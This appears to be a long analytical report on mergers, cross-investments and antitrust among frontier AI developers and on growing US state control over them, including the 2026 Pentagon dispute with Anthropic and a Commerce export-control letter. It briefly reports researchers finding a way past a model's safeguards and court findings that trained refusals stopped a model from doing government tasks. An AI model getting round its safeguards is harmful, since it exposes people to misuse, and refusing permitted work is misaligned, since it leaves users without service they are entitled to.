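None of the leading American developers has merged with another, but three hiring and licensing deals in 2024 resembled takeovers. In March Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million and hired most of its staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June. In August Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021.

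The start-ups carried on as separate companies, with Inflection turning to business customers and Character.AI keeping its chat app running, partly on open-weight models. The people who left had more influence on the race. Suleyman became head of Microsoft's AI business, which now trains its own MAI models, and Shazeer became a technical leader of Google's Gemini. Microsoft's deal therefore removed a small developer from the race and helped a very rich one start training large models itself.

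Because the buyers did not take over the start-ups' shares, it was unclear whether merger law covered these deals. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because it found that Inflection was not a strong competitor.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 was far larger. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Investors got 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, which gave them about a fifth of the combined company.

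Musk has often combined his businesses. xAI bought his social network X for $33 billion in March 2025, and Tesla, his car company, disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI a month before the merger (Fortune, 2026). DW reported that Musk said the aim was a "vertically-integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth". He had also talked of putting data centres in space.

The merger models barely apply to a deal like this, because SpaceX was not one of xAI's rivals. Money was probably part of the reason for the deal, since it gave xAI a much bigger company to draw on, although the combined business was also losing money. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion for 2025, counting all the merged businesses, and a loss of $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

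Since then SpaceX has earned a great deal by renting computing capacity to its competitors. The Colossus data centre in Memphis, which xAI built, used less than half its capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. In May 2026 Anthropic began renting about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and its sister site. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* cites SpaceX's prospectus for the price, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic has since ordered more capacity, and the $3.1 billion a month in more recent reports applies once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. SpaceX's AI unit also held talks over the summer about leasing computing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s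 AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, puts this rent at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, which looks slightly too high. The AI division brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.58 billion in the third quarter, or 52 percent. But by Tesla Mag's breakdown, the part of the division that rents out compute brought in $7.02 billion, including revenue from Grok's business customers and the coding tool Cursor, so rent was at most 48 percent of SpaceX's revenue.

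It is unclear whether SpaceX is leaving the race. In November Mike Nicolls, the president of its AI division, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic, and the company disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. But it has moved other engineers onto Grok's core abilities, and the division invested $16.44 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue, though some of that must be for tenants. The $60 billion purchase of Cursor also suggests that SpaceX intends to compete. Fortune (2026) put the price at 20 to 30 times Cursor's annual revenue, which would be a lot to pay if SpaceX did not hope to win Cursor's customers over to its own models.

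Musk holds 85.1 percent of the votes in SpaceX, so he could take it out of the AI race on his own. One reason not to is that Anthropic can cancel its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, which would leave SpaceX with a vast number of idle chips and no good model to run on them.

### Cross-investments

Cloud and chip companies have mostly bought stakes in developers instead of taking them over. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

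A passive stake in a rival weakens competition a little. Google owns 14 percent of Anthropic, so it loses 14 cents on its shares for every dollar of profit it takes from Anthropic. In a two-way race with equal costs, Google would spend about 0.21V instead of 0.25V, and Anthropic would spend almost as much as before. Google also gets something if Anthropic wins. The stake gives Google some of the advantages of a merger while Anthropic stays in the race as a separate developer.

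These stakes could make a later takeover easier. If a developer ran out of money, the companies that supply its compute and own some of its shares would lose the most if it collapsed, and they already know its business well. They might buy the rest of it within weeks if the law allowed.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a commitment that could remove a competitor from the race without any payment. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the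 next two years.

OpenAI's charter still contained the promise when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quoted it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the promise. The company is still competing with Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff who wanted to put more weight on safety.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. Developers trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating, lose little if others don't reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and would all suffer badly if nobody cooperated. If OpenAI stood down for another project under its charter, it would lose a great deal if that project didn't reciprocate, because it would have given up its own chance of winning the race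 and the charter cannot oblige the other project to share its gains. That is harder for OpenAI to accept than it was in 2018, because it now has investors who expect a return.

### What antitrust law allows

American law bars a merger whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". Companies must report most deals above about $130 million and then wait, usually for 30 days, while the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department decide whether to investigate. Either agency can go to court to stop a deal.

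In guidelines issued in 2023, the two agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl index by more than 0.01 and leaves it above 0.18. In the invented industry of four developers, even a merger of the two smallest would raise the index by 0.04, to 0.34. Almost any merger between frontier developers would look unlawful by that test, provided a court accepted that frontier models are a separate market. If the court counted every company that sells AI software, the shares would be much smaller and the merger might pass.

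The companies could reply that new developers will enter the market, that the merger cuts costs, or that one of them is about to collapse. On the last ground, a court can allow an otherwise unlawful merger if the weaker company faces imminent failure, could not reorganise in bankruptcy, and has tried and failed to find a buyer that would harm competition less. Courts rarely accept this defence, but a developer with huge losses whose investors suddenly withdrew would have a better case than most. A merger that regulators would have blocked might therefore become lawful within months.

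Competitors have more room to cooperate while staying separate. Felstead describes ways they could work together on safety, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and pooling compute for safety research. Agreeing to pause development is legally riskier, because competitors that jointly limit output can look like a cartel. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. That December, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

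Congress has relaxed antitrust law in places. A 1984 law on joint research requires courts to weigh a project's benefits against its harms, and spares companies that notify the government from paying triple damages. The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further, giving companies a defence against antitrust suits if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsored for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that makers of medical supplies could coordinate during the pandemic. If the government wanted AI developers to pool their work, it could therefore protect them from antitrust suits that would probably deter them from doing so on their own.

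### Combinations that governments arranged

Governments have pushed rivals together before, in circumstances that differed a good deal.

| Case | Situation | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft patents, 1917 | Orders rising fast in wartime | Threatened to take the patents | Shared patents, separate companies |
| RCA, 1919 | Rivalry with Britain over radio | Asked General Electric not to sell to a British company | One dominant radio company |
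| British aircraft, 1957–1960 | Orders cut | Offered contracts only to groups | About 20 aircraft makers reduced to two main groups |
| US defence, after 1993 | Orders cut | Encouraged mergers and helped pay for them | 51 main contractors reduced to 5 |

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held patents they could enforce against other aircraft makers. Congress had set aside $1 million in March to buy the main patents or take them by law. A government advisory committee then helped to broker a pool that let the companies share patents without merging. From July, members of a new manufacturers' association could use one another's patents for $200 per aircraft, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss.

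In *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up* (2015), Ron Katznelson and John Howells dispute the usual account that the pool ended a deadlock that had held back production. They argue that the patents had not blocked production, and that the government, by far the largest buyer of aircraft, wanted to use the patents cheaply. The pool lasted more than half a century beyond its wartime purpose, until an antitrust suit ended it in 1975.

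The creation of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) is a clearer case of rivalry between states. In early 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell its powerful long-distance transmitters to the British company Marconi, which led the world in radio. The US Navy had wanted radio to stay in public hands after the war, but Congress would not agree. In April, naval officers asked General Electric not to sell the transmitters. By October General Electric had set up RCA, which took over Marconi's American business. Foreigners could own no more than 20 percent of the new company, and a government representative could attend its board meetings.

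Over the next two years RCA agreed to share patents with AT&T and Westinghouse, which gave the group control of most of the country's important radio patents. The consolidation took less than three years and began with a request that General Electric had no legal duty to grant. In 1930 the Justice Department sued to break up the arrangement, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse gave up their RCA shares under a settlement.

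Britain's aircraft companies merged after the government cut their work. In April 1957 the government decided that missiles would replace most manned fighters and bombers, and cancelled several new aircraft. That September officials told manufacturers that only groups of companies could win the contract for the TSR-2, a new strike aircraft. By 1960 most of the industry had combined into the British Aircraft Corporation and Hawker Siddeley, with Westland building the helicopters. Handley Page refused to join either British group, won little government work afterwards and collapsed in 1970. The companies that had merged to build the TSR-2 lost that work in 1965, when the government cancelled the aircraft. France, by contrast, had nationalised much of its aircraft industry in 1936.

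American defence contractors faced similar pressure after the Cold War. In 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told their executives at a dinner that the Pentagon could no longer support them all. The Pentagon then let companies bill it for part of the cost of reorganising after a merger, if it expected to save money overall. Its report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) found that the number of main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to 5. But in 1998 the government sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal.

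Spending on new weapons had fallen by well over half since the mid-1980s. The entry condition, n = √(S/F), gives an estimate of the effect of that fall alone. If sales fall by 60 percent and fixed costs stay the same, the number of companies falls by 37 percent, from 51 to about 32. The estimate is crude because those companies made very different things, but the Pentagon's encouragement and the rising cost of developing each new weapon probably explain much of the remaining consolidation.

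The British and American defence mergers count against the idea that an arms race by itself causes companies to merge. American weapons spending rose quickly in the early 1980s, at a tense point in the race with the Soviet Union, yet dozens of main contractors survived. The American mergers came after the race ended. British companies did merge during the Cold War, but they did so because their government had decided to buy fewer aircraft.

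AI developers' sales are growing several-fold a year, so they are closer to the aircraft makers of 1917. The government was in a hurry then, but it had little reason to reorganise those companies because it could get what it needed by making them share patents. For AI, the equivalent would be an order or agreement to share research methods, compute or model weights. The creation of RCA suggests that fear of a foreign rival can produce a dominant company even without a fall in orders, though in that case the rival was about to buy the technology. If AI investment mostly stopped and the race with China continued, the defence mergers would become a better guide.

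### The national champions plan of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", among them Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The aim was to help the companies win foreign customers who might otherwise buy from China. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists the expected benefits as faster export licences, government support abroad and access to federal financing.

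The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program already offered those benefits, and the plan seems to have taken effect through it the next day. On 16 November the department designated 33 groups of companies, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The program had by then been renamed the American SI Exports Program because, the department explained, a September executive order had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead the 33 groups, and several lead more than one. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

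Each consortium offers foreign buyers a complete package of chips and data centres, data tools, AI models, security and applications. American officials promote the packages from what the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page calls a "menu". The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) set no limit on the number of consortia, and a company could join several. The scheme takes no developer out of the race, because a chip maker and a model developer that sell a package together are not rivals. It is much looser than RCA, which brought most of an industry's important patents under one group's control.

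The official rules use "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign companies, which may supply the main hardware or the AI models in packages for their own countries. This usage is consistent with an earlier National Champions Initiative described by MeriTalk, which was meant to bring partner countries' leading AI companies into American export packages. The American companies in the Journal's report are national champions in Hogarth's sense.

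Applicants could ask for loans, guarantees or government investment in their shares, but the Federal Register notice does not commit the government to providing any of these, or an export licence. The notice also states that joining a consortium gives no immunity from antitrust law, so rivals that used one to fix prices or divide up customers could still be sued.

Priority in export licensing may be the most valuable benefit. IT之家 reports that on the day Commerce designated the groups, it also extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. More sales now need a licence, and officials can decide case by case whether helping a group is in the national interest. A developer that wants to sell in those countries, or run its models in data centres there, has a new reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

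## State control without ownership

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the American government would gain control of AI developers one power at a time, and would probably never need to own them. They doubted Aschenbrenner's forecast that a Manhattan Project for AI would absorb the leading companies, because American policymakers prefer private competition. Google, Microsoft and Meta were also each worth more than $1 trillion, and had built their long-term plans around the AI laboratories that a government would have to take away. Cheng and Katzke also doubted that the government wanted everything that comes with ownership, since a chatbot subscription business is of little use to officials worried about Chinese spies.

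They sorted the possible powers, or levers, into thirteen sets. Officials could monitor a developer, take part in managing it, or draw it into government projects. They could limit which models it trains, whom it serves, what customers may do with its models and how much compute it uses. Other levers cover staff, the publication of research, cybersecurity and the containment of dangerous models. The remaining two are shareholdings and special taxes on profits. Officials can use most of these gently or harshly. For example, they might begin by asking a developer to report who its customers are, and later ban some of them.

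The obstacles to a takeover would shrink if the government were frightened enough. A president who believed that a company was months from building an AI far more capable than people could probably find the money and lawyers to take it over. Cheng and Katzke argued, however, that most officials would take years to become that worried and would try lesser powers first. They expected government involvement to grow over two to five years.

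State control grew faster over one company, Anthropic. Between late February and mid-June 2026, the government used or threatened to use four different legal instruments against it.

### The legal instruments

| Instrument | Who invokes it | What it does | How a company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president, usually through a department | Makes a company accept government orders and fill them first | Reject the order on limited grounds, or sue |
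| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Bar foreigners' access without a licence | Sue, on narrow grounds |
| Supply-chain-risk designation, 2010 law | The defence secretary | Excludes a supplier from national security systems | Sue in an ordinary federal court |
| Supply-chain-risk designation, 2018 law | The head of an agency | Excludes a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts | Petition the appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
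| Procurement terms | Any agency that buys AI | Set conditions for winning a contract | Turn the contract down |

The Defense Production Act can protect cooperating companies from antitrust suits. It also lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. Donald Trump used it in March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Joe Biden used its information-gathering power in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

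The act's power to force a developer to change a model is doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or one from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its safeguards is a new product, and that its usage policy is a regular term. The government could reply that it wants the same model with a different contract. That reply is fairly strong if the limits are only in the contract, but much weaker if the developer would have to retrain the model. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. A 2018 renewal ran until September 2025, so using them after that depends on a further extension.

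Export controls are quicker. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular sales. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, explains that the department has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, often before publishing a wider rule. Congress exempted decisions under the act from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company challenging one has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or broke the constitution. The company must obey in the meantime, or those responsible risk up to 20 years in prison.

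The two supply-chain laws are meant to keep compromised technology out of government computers. Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that a global supply chain left the military open to attack. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. Both laws require officials to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither lets the government order a company to do anything, so a designation works by making the company lose business.

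Procurement terms seem the mildest of these powers, because a company that refuses them loses only the contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the company's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026, so the Pentagon needed a stronger power to make Anthropic give way.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened, and most of the facts in it are undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

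In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, because it considered Claude too unreliable to pick targets and argued that the law on surveillance did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

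Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Amodei's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they cannot do without it.

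Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Google sells to the Pentagon, but it also owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. If Google and other suppliers had followed Hegseth's order literally, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power.

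In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic was a hostile party whose risk had become unacceptable. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here", but the two sides never signed it. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

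Competition between developers helped the Pentagon. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, Hegseth could not have threatened to switch suppliers, and he would probably have been more inclined to use the Defense Production Act. If mergers and exits reduce the number of developers, a government has fewer suppliers to switch to and more reason to use compulsion.

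### Two rulings

As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, the 2010 and 2018 laws have separate routes to court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

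Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on almost everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a hearing first. She also held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith is not an "adversary" under the 2010 law, and that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

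Her factual findings matter for other developers too. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, cannot see what the Pentagon asks it, and can change it only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests first. In the terms used earlier, the Pentagon already had access to Claude and something close to custody, and was fighting over the conditions attached to that access.

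On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. Anthropic had also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating its design.

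| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings are compatible on Anthropic's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. They accepted that Anthropic might well have noble intentions, but held that only its actions count under the 2018 law. The two courts disagree on free speech, because they found different reasons for the government's actions in the same dispute. This may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which are full of insults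 about Anthropic's politics, while the appeals court was judging the narrower exclusion.

The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" reaches well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the law do. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, an agency that dislikes those refusals can exclude the developer, which gives the government some indirect influence over how companies train their models.

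The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot plan around a tool that might not perform a lawful task. But this seems a better argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, than for calling Anthropic a security threat.

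The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. It covers the Pentagon and contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

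The designation has worked poorly as a means of control. Anthropic puts the lost business in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but it kept both restrictions and later sold shares at a valuation above $1 trillion. By April, some agencies were starting to use its new model, Mythos. The dispute may still have served as a warning to smaller developers, which could not survive losses on that scale.

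### The export-control letter of 12 June

Hegseth had wanted Claude with fewer restrictions, but in June the Commerce Department worried that Anthropic's restrictions were too easy to get around.

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for the general public, alongside Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials feared that foreigners could use the models to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other companies' models. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export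 controls on latest AI models*.

On Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no specific reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

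Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the rule concerned foreigners. Lutnick had used export law to obtain something very like release authority, which no American statute gives to anyone.

The legal basis was new. The department had previously proposed to control a model's weights, but never the model itself. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export if the user receives no code or technology. Anthropic's customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, so under that guidance their use was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that some lawmakers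 thought it had none.

The third novelty was the letter's reach. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of China, Russia and a few other countries. Concern about Chinese intelligence could justify requiring a licence for users in China, but requiring one for a Canadian accountant is much harder to justify. A company with staff in Canada that used Fable 5 sued to overturn the order. The controls have since ended, and if the courts decide that this leaves nothing to rule on, they may never settle whether Lutnick had the power to impose them.

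On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, mostly American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". For four days a cabinet secretary therefore decided which organisations could use a private company's best model. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

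Anthropic got its models back when the department dropped the licence requirement in return for a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* describes four commitments, including giving the government access to models before release for evaluation. The letter was in force for less than three weeks, but the commitments apply to future models.

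Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute, and the lack of an explanation for why one company's models needed treatment that others did not. There is little evidence either way. The government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April, and an administration might act on a reported route to dangerous cyber capabilities regardless of who had built the model.

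### Early access by agreement

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new frontier models, with 30 days of early access for the government. Agencies must run the scheme, but developers are not required to join, and one that joins and then releases its model early breaks no law.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was an early test of state control without ownership. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it had shown the new models to the government and would, at the government's request, release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected wider release within weeks. OpenAI was under no binding order to wait, but it knew what had happened to a rival two weeks before, and a company in that position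 may not feel free to refuse a request.

The White House Accord on AI of 29 September has a similar weakness, because it is not a statute. Unless a law, regulation or contract gives its promises legal force, anyone who breaks one risks the government's displeasure but no automatic penalty.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | 2 June | Agencies must offer the scheme; developers may ignore it |
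| Letter to Anthropic | 12 June | Anthropic had to get a licence or block foreigners, until 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 request | 26 June | Nothing; OpenAI agreed to wait |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Nothing by itself, without a law or contract behind it |

Giving officials early access to a model need not slow its developer down if they test it while the company runs its own tests. If early access adds 30 days, a developer with a six-month lead loses a sixth of that lead to any rival that doesn't wait. Developers are more likely to keep a promise to give early access when they expect their rivals to do the same, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee.

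A statute could define the danger that triggers a delay, apply the same rule to every company and let each one appeal. Just Security suggested that a government unwilling to consider wider safety rules may be left with only private, one-off orders like the June letter. Officials who dislike regulation can end up with more discretion over individual companies than a regulator would have.

### Cryptography in the 1990s

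The American government has tried before to keep widely useful software away from foreigners. Jade Leung's Oxford thesis *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) compares how the state, companies and researchers competed for control of cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology. Of these, cryptography is the closest parallel to the June letter, because in both cases the government used export law to restrict a product that companies wanted to sell to everyone.

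Strong encryption was legally a munition until 1996, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Companies could easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a computer can try one by one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995, a French student broke a message protected by the export version in eight days.

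The government also tried to shape products at home. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held a copy of each key to use with legal authorisation. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, few people bought it, and the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to bypass the copied key. In 1996 Bill Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys.

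By January 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions, largely because of foreign competition. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted more than 800 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries, so the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to get it. Banks and retailers also wanted strong encryption everywhere because of online shopping. The permitted keys, meanwhile, had become too easy to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

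Pressure also came from the courts, where Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code is speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, but later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. More than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The companies therefore had customers, judges and legislators on their side. The state's remaining argument was that controls still helped its spies.

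The government has a stronger position with a closed model like Fable 5 than it had with encryption software. Anyone could copy an encryption program, and supporters of one, PGP, legally exported its source code by printing it in a book. Customers of a closed AI model never receive a copy, so the developer can cut them off in minutes. The government doesn't have this advantage with open-weight models, which are as hard to recall as PGP was.

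The availability of foreign alternatives is the better guide to how long controls might last. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, so a control on a new American model protects a smaller lead each month. Once Chinese developers caught up, a permanent control would mostly send customers to them. A delay of a few weeks avoids that problem, which may be why the June controls ended so much faster than the cryptography controls. If the leading American models pulled years ahead, however, the pressure that ended the cryptography controls would be much weaker.

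### Proposals for control by statute

Amodei has asked Congress for controls that go further than anything the government did in 2026. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and giving the government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The power to block training would give the government some control over research direction, which no existing instrument gives it directly.

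Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry regulator. American finance has long had one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Stockbrokers must belong to it and fund it, and it can fine or expel them. A government commission supervises it. A similar body for AI could probably hire experts more easily than a federal agency, because it would not be tied to government salaries. But there are hundreds of times more brokers than frontier developers, and a regulator that got most of its money from four or five companies would find it hard to expel one.

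David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would end up using the regulator for their own benefit. The entry condition shows how this could happen. If compliance raised every developer's fixed cost from 25 to 35, the market with room for four developers would have room for only three (√(400/35) ≈ 3.4), and the strongest companies would survive and face less competition.

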